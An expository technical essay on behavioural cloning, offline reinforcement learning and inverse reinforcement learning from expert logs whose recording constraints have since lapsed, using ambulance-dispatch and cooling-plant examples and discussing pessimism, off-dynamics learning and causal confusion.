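# Learning from expert logs recorded under constraints that no longer hold

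## Expert logs and three ways of learning from them

An expert log records situations and the actions a skilled person took in them, sometimes with the outcomes. Hospitals log treatments, ambulance services log dispatches, and network operators log routing changes. Machine-learning researchers use these logs to train systems that act in the expert's place and to work out what the expert wanted, on the idea that choices are evidence of goals. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that such logs are appealing because often nobody can write the goal down, and the closest substitute is "a log of decisions made by someone who knew what they were doing".

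Rules, equipment, staff shortages and late information limit what experts can do. These limits shape the decisions in a log, but the log seldom records them, and they can end while the log is still in use. A system trained on ten-year-old decisions may keep following a rule that its owner dropped five years ago. How useful the old log still is depends on the learning method and on what exactly has changed.

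### What a log contains

One row of an ambulance dispatcher's log, for example, might hold a time (14:32), a complaint (chest pain), an address on the north side of town, the positions of two free ambulances (units 3 and 7), the dispatcher's choice (unit 7) and the result (arrival after eleven minutes). The first four entries describe the situation, the choice is the action and the result is the outcome. According to the recorded positions, unit 3 was nearer.

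The row does not show whether the dispatcher was free to send unit 3, which rules applied that afternoon, what the dispatcher had just heard over the radio, or why unit 7 seemed the better choice. Few logs record this information, because their designers wanted a record for billing, audit or legal defence, and the people working there already knew the rules.

The usual formal frame for such data is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out with a handful of parts:

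- The state $s$ is the situation: the waiting calls and the position of every unit.
- The action $a$ is what the dispatcher does, and $A(s)$ is the set of actions feasible in state $s$, the choice set.
- The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. Traffic, crew speed and the arrival of new calls all enter here.
- The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for how good the action is, in the eyes of whoever is choosing.
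- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for acting: the probability of each action in each state.

For old logs, the choice set $A(s)$ may matter more than anything else in the list, though it is easy to overlook. The log records the action taken but rarely the other actions that were available.

Rawat and Rust point out that the person choosing usually sees more than the analyst does, which complicates every method below. Their notation for the full situation is $(s, \varepsilon)$, where $s$ is the recorded part and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the chooser saw and the analyst did not. A dispatcher who follows a deterministic rule given $(s,\varepsilon)$ will look erratic to someone who has only $s$, sending unit 7 one afternoon and unit 3 the next from what appears to be the same position.

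### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats the log as a set of labelled examples. The input is pairs of states and actions, the objective is to predict the action from the state, and the output is a policy. In the simplest version, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, take as their starting point, the learner searches a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies for the one that disagrees with the expert least often:

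$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_i) \neq a_i\}.$$

In practice engineers more often maximise the probability that the policy assigns to the logged actions (that is, they minimise the "log loss"), but the idea is the same. The method doesn't use outcomes, so deleting the whole column of arrival times would not change the clone. The method also doesn't require a good expert, since Foster and colleagues allow the expert's policy to be anything and measure success as closeness to it.

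This means cloning takes little effort. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that a robot's controller is hard to design by hand, from the processing of raw sensor data to the motor commands. Demonstrations let a learner fit all of it at once. However, cloning can't distinguish the dispatcher's good habits from the bad ones, or either from habits that a rule imposed.

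### Offline reinforcement learning

To do better than the expert, a learner needs to know which results are good. Offline reinforcement learning therefore takes a log with rewards in it, rows of the form $(s, a, r, s')$. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

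from the fixed log alone, with no new trials. (The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards.) The output is again a policy. The ban on trials is what makes the method attractive for medicine or emergency services, where no manager would let a half-trained program send ambulances at random to see what happens.

For the dispatcher, the reward might be the negative of the response time. Someone has to choose that reward, because the log records the eleven-minute response time but not whether response time is the right measure of success.

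Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates how offline reinforcement learning differs from cloning with a made-up log of 100,000 decisions in a communications network. In 97% of them, the operators follow a cautious rule and get an average reward of 16. In the other 3%, they reallocate bandwidth aggressively and average 21. A clone imitates the majority and ends up near 16. Offline reinforcement learning gives more weight to the rare, higher-reward actions, and Bista estimates that it would probably average between 17 and 18. It stays well short of 21 because the usual algorithms are designed to penalize actions that appear too rarely in the log to judge.

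That 21 also calls for caution because the operators may have reallocated bandwidth only on quiet nights, when any action would have produced a good result. Levine and colleagues describe learning from logs as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened had the expert acted otherwise. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, stresses that the analyst of a fixed log cannot change the assignments that produced it. Reading the log causally therefore requires assumptions, mainly that it records everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result. A log that omits the dispatcher's radio is unlikely to meet that assumption.

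### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning takes logged states, actions and next states, without rewards, and looks for a reward function under which the logged behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. An engineer can then use that reward function to train a policy. From the dispatcher's log, the method might infer how many minutes of delay in reaching a patient with a sprained ankle the dispatcher would accept to reach a patient in cardiac arrest one minute sooner.

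Most current versions assume a particular link between reward and choice. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. The expert picks whichever action has the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the part the analyst cannot see. If these unseen parts follow a standard bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the probability of each choice is

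$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a' \in A(s)} \exp Q(s,a')}.$$

The algorithm then looks for the reward that makes the logged choices most probable. Kang proves that the same formula follows from a different account, in which the expert sees nothing extra but gets a bonus for keeping their choices varied. No number of logged decisions can distinguish the two accounts. The sum in the denominator runs over $A(s)$, so the analyst has to supply the choice set even if nobody recorded it.

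*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the main reason to infer a reward function when cloning already yields a policy: a reward function provides a basis for evaluating changes to the environment in which people decide. For example, a policy describes what the dispatcher did with the ambulances and roads available at the time, but a correctly inferred reward should still apply after the service buys ten more ambulances.

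Rawat and Rust give a good example from economics, where the same technique is called dynamic discrete choice. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no direct evidence of how people would behave under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from choices made under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. This result is computed from a model, so it depends on the inferred preferences being right. A clone of Danish car buyers could not have produced it, because a clone would only reproduce the choices they made under the high tax.

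The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust report that engineers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But the method still has the problem that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well.

### Ordinary distribution shift

Cloning has a well-known weakness even when nothing in the world changes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car trained on a human driver's record. A driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a moment later, so the learner comes to rely on its previous action to predict the next. If it brakes once by mistake on the road, that action becomes part of its input and it brakes again, and it has never seen a demonstration of how to recover.

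The dispatcher's clone can fail in much the same way. It sends the wrong unit to one call and leaves the north side without cover, which the human dispatcher never allowed. The next call then arrives in a situation that never occurs in the log, so the clone has no example to base its choice on.

A rough calculation shows how much errors can compound. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations of the kind the expert met, and a shift consists of $H$ decisions. The first error happens at any given step with probability of about $\epsilon$, and the clone may then keep erring for the rest of the shift, adding up to $H$ errors. Summing over $H$ steps gives about $H^2\epsilon$. Levine and colleagues state this as a theorem (with an added constant) and note that no better guarantee is possible in general. With 50 calls and a 1% error rate, errors that did not compound would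 average half a wrong dispatch per shift, whereas the worst case under the quadratic bound is 25.

The classic remedy, called DAgger, is to let the clone run, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in them. This lowers the bound to about $H\epsilon$. It requires an expert who is still available to ask, and with an old log there often isn't one.

More recent theory is more favorable to plain cloning. Foster and colleagues show that with the log loss, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the error grows at most in proportion to $H$, as it does with DAgger. When they trained clones of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari game player, longer tasks did not make performance worse. But the proof assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own. Spencer and colleagues also find that cloning does very well on the common benchmarks,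 which they attribute to the benchmarks being easy in this respect. They consider the hard cases to be those where the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and the expert never visited some of the states the learner will reach. They list partial observability as one reason the learner may be unable to represent the expert's policy.

Human logs look much more like the hard cases. When a dispatcher acts on unrecorded information, they appear in the log to choose at random among several actions. Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth can return for experts who choose at random.

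### When the conditions change

In the last few paragraphs, nothing about the world changes, including the roads, the rules and the ambulances. The clone drifts into unfamiliar situations only through its own mistakes, so a perfect clone would never drift.

A different problem arises when the recording conditions differ from the deployment conditions. The *recording conditions* are the rules, tools, information, incentives and capacity in force while the log was accumulating. The *deployment conditions* are the same things where the trained system will act. The two can differ in any part of the formal frame. If the county abolishes a rule against sending ambulances across a district boundary, $A(s)$ grows. A new bridge changes $P$. A contract that fines the service for late arrivals changes the dispatcher's reward, and satellite tracking changes what the dispatcher can know.

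Even a perfect clone makes mistakes when the recording constraints no longer hold, because it copies what the expert did in familiar situations where the expert would now act differently. Engineers usually test a clone on rows of the log held back from training, but this does not catch these mistakes. Those rows were recorded under the same constraints, so a policy that still obeys them gets a perfect score. More data of the same kind does not help either. The theorems above do not cover this case, since they compare the learner with the expert in the same decision process.

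Researchers sometimes build such gaps on purpose. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on data from simulated bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, then tested them at the normal values and at double those values. The agents can interpolate to the normal values, which lie between the two training settings, but must extrapolate to the doubled ones. The experimenter knows what changed and by how much, but working logs are messier. Bista notes that the way operators made decisions may have changed during data collection, in which case a single log mixes several sets of recording conditions, and a learner may exploit "artifacts of old operational procedures".

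A learner can go wrong on the chest-pain row in four ways. If the dispatcher passed over unit 3 because of a district boundary rule that has since been dropped, the row reflects a *lapsed constraint*. If the log records open radio channels, and unit 7's channel was open because the dispatcher had already picked that crew, a clone that treats the open channel as a reason to send unit 7 shows *causal confusion*, because it relies on something that accompanied the decision but did not cause it. The dispatcher may have heard that unit 3 had a flat tyre, which is *unlogged knowledge*. Or the official procedure was to send the nearest unit, and the dispatcher deliberately broke it because unit 3's data terminal kept losing messages. That is a *workaround*, and it stops making sense once the terminal is repaired.

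## What happens when a constraint is lifted after the log was made

The loss from copying a lapsed rule, such as the dispatcher's district boundary, is easier to calculate for a cooling plant. The plant's dial can be set to low, medium or high, with net benefits of 2, 5 and 9 a day respectively. Over the 1,000 days in the log, a noise permit forbade high, and the operators ran the plant on medium for 953 days and on low for 47. The permit has since lapsed, so high is now allowed.

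Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that were feasible under the recording conditions, and $\Pi_1$ the set that is feasible at deployment. Let $J_0(\pi)$ and $J_1(\pi)$ measure how well a policy $\pi$ serves the expert's goal under the old and the new conditions. The best policy then and the best policy now are

$$\pi_0^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} J_0(\pi), \qquad \pi_1^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} J_1(\pi).$$

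A limit is a lapsed constraint if it has ended, the goal is the same in both periods, and $J_1(\pi_1^*) > J_1(\pi_0^*)$. At the plant, the best old policy was to always choose medium and the best new one is to always choose high, so keeping the old policy yields 4 less per day than switching.

The inequality excludes limits that never affected the operators' choices. If high were worth only 4, the operators would have avoided it anyway, and the end of the permit would change nothing. The condition on goals excludes cases where the goals themselves change. If an owner starts to care about carbon emissions, the log is also out of date, even though no constraint has lapsed.

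### Five kinds of limit

A limit other than a permit could have held the plant at medium, and the kind of limit affects what the log looks like afterwards.

- Permitted actions: the noise permit is of this kind. When it ends, the log has no rows at all for the new option.
- Equipment and dynamics: suppose the old compressor overheated on high, and the owner has replaced it. The dial is the same but the machine behind it behaves differently. If the operators ever tried high, the log holds rows that show it failing, which may be worse than no rows, since a learner will trust them.
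- Available information: without a weather forecast, operators cannot cool the building ahead of a hot afternoon. A forecast lets a policy depend on something new. Every setting may already occur in the log, but on badly chosen days.
- Incentives and penalties: a tariff that charged heavily for peak electricity would make high a bad bargain. The goal (a cool building at low cost) survives a change of tariff, but the old reward column is wrong. An engineer can recompute it if the log recorded electricity use as well as money.
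- Time and staffing: perhaps high needs a second engineer on site, and the plant had one to spare only on Tuesdays. High then occurs in the log, but only on Tuesdays, and a learner may take the weekday for the reason.

One event can change several of these at once. A new compressor may also be quieter, so the high setting would meet a noise limit that still applies.

### What cloning earns at the plant

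Behavioural cloning copies the proportions in the log. A clone that reproduces them exactly earns

$$0.953 \times 5 + 0.047 \times 2 \approx 4.86$$

a day, when 9 is available. Of the shortfall of 4.14, the lapsed permit accounts for 4. The other 0.14 comes from the 47 days on low, which were mistakes even under the old rules. A clone that always takes the operators' most common action removes those mistakes and earns 5.

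### Why offline reinforcement learning also stays with medium

Offline reinforcement learning uses the reward column, but it still can't learn from this log that high is better. It can estimate that low is worth about 2 and medium about 5, but no row contains a reward for high.

The technical term for what the log covers is its support. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the support in a state $s$ as the set of actions whose share of the logged decisions exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$:

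$$\mathrm{supp}_{\mathcal D}(s) = \{a : \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(a \mid s) > \epsilon\}.$$

With a threshold of 1%, the plant's support is low and medium.

The learner chooses by comparing all the settings, so it still needs a value for high. In a simple table, that value is whatever the programmer initially set, often zero, and the learner picks medium. A neural network instead extrapolates a value, which may be wildly wrong. Because the algorithm picks the highest value, it favors settings whose values are overestimated. In tasks with many steps, it then bases further estimates on those errors. Rawat simulated a retailer pricing perishable stock and found that a method with no protection against this problem reached 24.7% of the best possible return, while a plain clone of the retailer's past pricing reached 96.8%.

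The standard protection is pessimism: subtract a penalty that grows as the data get thinner. A common form is

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimate from the data, $n(s,a)$ counts the rows and $c$ sets the strength. With $c = 5$, medium drops from 5 to about 4.84 and low from 2 to about 1.27. High has no rows, so its penalty has no upper limit, and in practice the algorithm gives it the lowest value it allows. Even a network that happened to guess 9 for high would end up choosing medium.

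Rawat gives a similar example, in which the owner of an engine must decide when to replace it. The log has forty rows for each of three combinations of mileage and action, but none for replacing the engine at high mileage, which is the correct action there. The true value of that replacement is 4.31, but the unprotected method leaves its estimate at 0, and conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, puts it at −2.78. Both methods estimate the value of keeping the worn engine at about 2, so neither replaces it.

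*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves almost as if it were maximizing reward under the constraint that it never leave the support of the log. At the plant, that constraint forbids high, just as the permit did, so the learning algorithm reimposes the restriction after it has been lifted.

Theorems that promise near-optimal results from a log, including Li and colleagues', usually assume that the log covers whatever the optimal policy would do. A lapsed ban breaks this assumption because the optimal policy now consists of the one action that nobody could take while the log was being recorded. Rawat cites a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, without this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the logged policy. Better tuning doesn't remove this limit. Tan, Li and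 colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, automatically adjust how closely a learner follows the logged behaviour, and report an average gain of 35% over their baseline on 39 benchmark datasets. Their bound on the remaining gap still depends on how far the logged policy is from the best one.

### Forbidden and dangerous actions look the same

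Pessimism looks like a plain error so far, but the example has not yet included a setting that operators avoided because it was harmful. If the dial had a fourth setting, boost, which wrecks the machine and has a net benefit of −50, no operator would have used it and the log would be the same: 953 days of medium and 47 of low. No calculation on those 1,000 rows can show that high is missing because a permit forbade it, while boost is missing because the operators knew better than to use it.

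An optimistic rule, which assumes untried actions will do well, would have to choose between high and boost at random. Its expected result on the first day is $(9 - 50)/2 = -20.5$, compared with 5 for the pessimistic rule.

Real logs contain many gaps like the absence of boost, and these gaps are a large part of why pessimism works. Li and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. The robot often hopped better than the policy that had produced the data. They argue that such recordings stop when something goes wrong, so a policy that stays where the data are plentiful also stays upright. In medicine and robotics, where qualified people collect the data or step in to prevent disasters, gaps can similarly indicate danger. Li and colleagues caution that the bias in the data can also work against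 what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour. The cooling plant, whose log lacks boost, is an example.

Sometimes an action missing from the log is neither dangerous nor needed. Jeen deleted every leftward move from the log of a simulated maze and tested two learners on reaching two different goals. The ordinary learner overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal. The other learner lowered its value estimates for those moves and reached both. This pessimism did no harm because the best available route to each goal was already in the data.

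*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies choices like the plant's, where one day's setting has no effect on the next. It compares rules that add a bonus for uncertainty (optimism), subtract a penalty for it (pessimism) or do neither. All three are equally good by the worst-case standard, up to a logarithmic factor, and none is best on every problem. Pessimism does well when the log contains plenty of data on at least one good action. Optimism does best when people tried all the bad actions often and the good ones rarely.

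Xiao and colleagues do find an argument for pessimism as a default. Suppose the plant's log covers two of four settings, and every pair of settings is equally likely to be the covered pair. Under their formula, pessimism has the better guarantee for at least five of the six possible pairs. But permits don't remove settings at random. A noise limit removes the powerful ones, which may be the most productive, and fear of wrecking the machine removes powerful ones too. The owner needs to find out how the missing settings compare with the logged ones, and the five-in-six figure averages over that difference.

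How sure would the owner have to be? Let $p$ be the probability that an untried setting is the forbidden one (worth 9) and $1-p$ the probability that it is the destructive one (worth −50). For a single day, trying it beats medium if

$$9p - 50(1-p) > 5,$$

which requires $p$ above about 93%. Over $N$ days, if a wrecked machine ends operations for good, the condition becomes $N(9p - 5) > 50(1-p)$. At even odds no number of days is enough, because the expected gain from finding a good setting never makes up for the days lost after a wreck. At 90%, two days are enough.

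The evidence that raises $p$ from 50% to 90% lies outside the log. A copy of the permit would explain the absence of high, and the manufacturer's manual would probably explain boost. Dates can also help. If high was common until the week the permit came into force and then vanished, the permit is the likely reason, and the older rows show what results high produced. A retired operator may also know why a setting was not used.

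### Learning when the machine or the menu has changed

Some recent methods are designed for cases where conditions have changed and the engineer knows it. When the equipment has changed, the problem is usually called off-dynamics reinforcement learning. *MOBODY* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which two decision processes have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. The learner has a large log from the old process and a very small one from the new. *MOBODY* learns a model of the new transitions and uses it to try out policies in simulation, whereas other methods rely on the old rows that still resemble the new process. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes the same mismatch between the dynamics that produced a log and those under which the policy will run.

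*MOBODY*'s setting fits the plant with the new compressor but not the lapsed permit, where the physics stayed the same and more actions became available. It also assumes that somebody has already run the new machine for a while.

*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) studies learners that start from an old log and then gather new data in a shifted environment. It finds that whether the old data are informative depends on both the size of the shift and the coverage of the log. When the shift was large, an earlier algorithm for this setting could do worse than a learner that discarded the old log. The analysis also suggests that, when new data will follow, the first stage should extract as much information as possible from the log instead of enforcing pessimism.

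The closest work on new actions is by Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*. They note that the usual methods never choose an action that appeared after the log was made, and they address this by describing actions by their features. A video service may never have shown a thumbnail with two particular characters, a large title and the title at the bottom, but it has shown each of those features in other thumbnails. If the features contribute separately to the reward, the learner can estimate the value of the new combination by adding up their contributions.

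The method needs two conditions. First, every feature value must occur in the log for every kind of user, and a chosen group of features must occur in all its combinations. Second, the reward must be a sum of separate contributions, with interactions allowed only inside that group. Kishimoto and colleagues combine this feature-based estimate with a conventional one that is better at ranking the old actions. On artificial data with 243 possible actions, and on records from a video app, the combined method chose promising new actions while earning about the same overall reward as the best conventional method. As they strengthened the interactions that the second condition rules out, the feature-based estimate alone got worse. The combined method was less affected because its tuning shifted weight to the conventional estimate.

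The plant's dial fails the first condition, because "high" is a feature value that no row contains. If the settings were combinations of fan speed and compressor stage, and the operators had used full fan with stage one and half fan with stage two, the method could estimate full fan with stage two. That estimate would then be wrong only if the second condition failed. Machines tend to break because of interactions, where each part copes with the load until another part is also at its limit. An engineer using a cruder method might draw a straight line through low at 2 and medium at 5, which would put high at 8, nearly the right value, and boost at 11.

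Both lines of work assume that the engineer can list what changed. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) considers action sets that grow, shrink, change in part or change completely, and identifies partial change as hard because the learner must first work out which actions are new and which have gone. A noise permit has a known expiry date, but the engineer may get no notice when a software update changes what half the buttons do.

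### Using the old policy as a starting point

If the log can't give the value of high, an obvious answer is to try it. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the plant example in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their learner faces two slot machines for 100 rounds, with a log that contains only the first machine, which pays out half the time. They trained several models on the log, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the learner always plays the first machine, however good the second one is. Without the penalty, the learner treats the models as a range of possibilities, tries the second machine for a few rounds and then settles on the better of the two. It does slightly worse than the penalized learner if the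 second machine is bad and much better if it is good.

They scaled the idea up to 33 standard datasets. Removing the penalty brings back the inflated guesses described above. They counter this by simulating far ahead, typically 64 to 512 steps, so that less depends on any one guess. Overall, the method performs about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it sets new records on seven datasets. Its advantage is clearest where the logged behaviour was poor.

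In their 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues conclude that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should prepare it to improve and shouldn't treat an action outside the log as bad when it is only uncertain. They give changed conditions as one reason. They also warn that once training has pushed an action's probability close to zero, later practice may have trouble raising it again. A pessimistic policy trained on the plant's log might therefore take a very long time to try high, even if it were completely free to experiment.

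They discuss the main objection, that caution should come first in high-stakes settings, and concede that some caution may still be necessary. I think boost shows how much, because a wrecked compressor ends the experiment, while a bad slot machine only wastes a few rounds. A learner that weighs possibilities will leave boost alone if it starts out believing that unfamiliar settings may be ruinous, but the log can't supply that belief, so someone has to build it in. It is also unclear how well adaptation works in practice. When Jeen let several pretrained policies continue learning online for 250,000 steps, none consistently improved on its starting performance. Ni and colleagues list the theory of adaptation under changed conditions as an open problem and note that few benchmarks measure such adaptation.

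### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the permit expires through a clerical oversight, making high legal, but the neighbours still want to sleep. Whether the constraint has lapsed depends on what the 9 includes. If the owner cares about the neighbours and their lost sleep is worth 6, the true value of high is 3 and medium is still best. By the definition, the permit has lapsed but the constraint has not. If the owner computed the 9 from the plant's accounts alone, the calculation recommends high, and the outdated clone, which still chooses medium, behaves better than the optimised policy. Rules often exist for reasons that nobody put into the reward, so one has to check whether the reason for a repealed rule still holds before treating the constraint as lapsed.

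Habits cause a different difficulty, because a constraint can shape decisions after it has ended. Say the permit ended in March but the operators stayed on medium until December out of habit. The rows after March were recorded under the same conditions as deployment, so by the definition they involve no lapsed constraint. The operators were just no longer doing the best they could. Discarding the rows before March would still leave a log that is all medium, since the expiry date only shows when decisions could have changed. It may even make things worse, because an analyst inferring goals from the remaining rows would see free choices and conclude that the operators like medium.

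In the last case, other people have made decisions that rely on the limit. While high was illegal, a clinic opened next door and put its recovery ward on the plant's side, and the power company installed a transformer sized for medium. Both exist because of the original permit, though neither was a reason for it. The 9 applies to running at high in the neighbourhood as it was before, and today the same setting might trip the transformer and cut the clinic's power. The definition handles this as long as $J_1$ describes the world as it is now, including whatever was built because of the limit. An owner who deletes the ban from an old model and changes nothing else is computing the best policy for the neighbourhood as it was before the clinic and the transformer were there.

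## Causal confusion: copying what accompanied the decision

Suppose the cooling plant's permit had forbidden the high setting only at night, from ten until six. A sign on the control panel lit up during those hours, and the operators ran the plant on medium whenever they saw it lit. The log records the sign, the time and the dial setting. The sign is lit in every row between ten and six and in no others, so a clone can predict the setting perfectly from either the sign or the time. Then the permit lapses and an electrician disconnects the sign. A clone that relies on the sign now runs the plant on high all night, but one that relies on the time still switches to medium at ten every evening. That loses the owner 4 × 8/24, or about 1.33 a day, if the benefits build up evenly over the day.

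The clone that relies on the clock shows causal confusion, since the operators relied on the sign. This differs from unlogged knowledge because the log records the sign, but the learner used a different column. If nobody had recorded the sign, the clock would be the best clue available, and the owner would have to find the missing information elsewhere.

### Why a test on the log does not reveal it

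*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks of the same design learn to drive from a human driver's recordings. One gets a picture of the windscreen and dashboard, the other the same picture with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that can see it has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after somebody brakes, that network has no cue for when to start braking.

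The usual test, running the model on recordings held back from training, doesn't reveal this error because the human was driving in those recordings too, so the light and the brake still go together. In the notation of causal inference, the log shows $P(A \mid X)$, how often the driver took action $A$ in situation $X$. To work when conditions change, a policy needs $P(A \mid do(X))$, what the driver would do if someone set $X$ by hand. If a mechanic wired the brake light to stay on, the driver would brake no more often than before, but the old recordings don't show this.

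Extra columns can therefore make a clone worse, because any of them may match the expert's actions without causing them. To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five tasks: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley (MountainCar), the simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small digit in the corner of the screen. Control clones saw the screen without the digit or, in the other two tasks, a random number instead of the previous action. Both groups learned from the same demonstrations and reached almost zero error on held-out data. With more demonstrations, the control clones approached the expert's score. The clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the control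 clones did but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also point to a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V. A clone given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving in the game, it covered little more than half the distance the other did, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Causal confusion would be expected to produce this pattern, but the experiment did not establish that past actions were the reason.

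### Choosing the right columns by trial

De Haan and colleagues examined whether a statistical test on the log could find the true causes of the expert's actions in MountainCar, where the expert acted on two variables and the previous action was the misleading third. The true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the misleading variable carried 0.65. A common way to separate causes from correlates is to measure how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. The three variables added only 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so a standard algorithm would classify none of them as a cause. The present state adds almost nothing because the laws of motion determine it from the previous state and action.

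Their remedy therefore goes beyond the log:

1. Split the observation into $n$ separate variables. For game screens, another network first compresses each picture into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train a single policy that can work from any subset of the variables. A mask $G$ of zeros and ones says which variables count as causes, and the policy is $\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\, G])$, where $\odot$ blanks out the variables with a zero. The mask changes at random during training. With three variables there are $2^3 = 8$ masks.
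3. Choose a mask by experiment. Either run the policy with different masks and see which variables go with high scores, or find the situations where the masks disagree most and ask the expert what to do in them.

After tens of trial runs, the method had found the right variables in MountainCar and the hopping task, and it scored nearly as well as the control clones. In Pong it discarded the digit and kept the ball and the paddles. Asking the expert also worked on the two simpler tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect predictor of score.

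If the log is old, it may be impossible to run trials or question the expert. It is easier to find out when people filled in each field. Someone who knows that the brake light comes on after the driver brakes can delete the brake-light column without an experiment.

### The copycat problem

In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the misleading column was always the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) show in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the same failure, which they call the copycat problem, happens when nobody adds such a column. In their example, the recorded driver brakes for a long time at a red light, then presses the throttle once it turns green. A policy that repeats the last action is wrong only when the driver switches from brake to throttle, so it would score 99% over 100 decisions but never start moving on the road.

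The problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the recorded history makes past actions easy to recover. A clone can often infer the last action from two successive camera frames, so deleting the action column doesn't help. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have called this failure the copycat problem, the inertia problem and causal confusion.

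Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated robots. They trained clones on the two latest observations, then trained a small network to predict each next action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks, and for the hopping robot the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the clones as for the expert. The clones that were most predictable compared with their experts also tended to earn the least reward. Six tasks are few, and a hard task could produce both results, but individual runs fit the same pattern. For example, some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

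Their remedy needs no trial runs. A second network is trained to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features, and training penalises the clone when that network succeeds. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the clone only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action does not already provide. This improved performance across the tasks. But the engineer has to know in advance which information is misleading, and at the plant the engineer would already have to suspect the clock.

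Not all newer robot policies copy their previous action. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) ran a similar test on two kinds of clone. Clones that predict a single best action depended on the previous action more than the expert did, as in the older work. Diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually refining random noise, depended on it 10 to 100 times less than the expert. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones, along with related changes, tripled success rates on average. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) used past-action prediction throughout and did not always find a benefit. Whether a clone copies too much or too little seems to depend on its design, so an engineer has to test each one.

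### Is it only distribution shift?

Spencer and colleagues, who described the car that keeps braking because it has just braked, dispute that causality has much to do with these failures. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder because they influence both what the clone sees and what the expert does now. Spencer and colleagues reply that the log records that state and action, so a learner can take them into account. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, plain cloning would recover that policy. On this reading, clones fail because they have too little data or too limited a network, and feedback then makes the failures worse.

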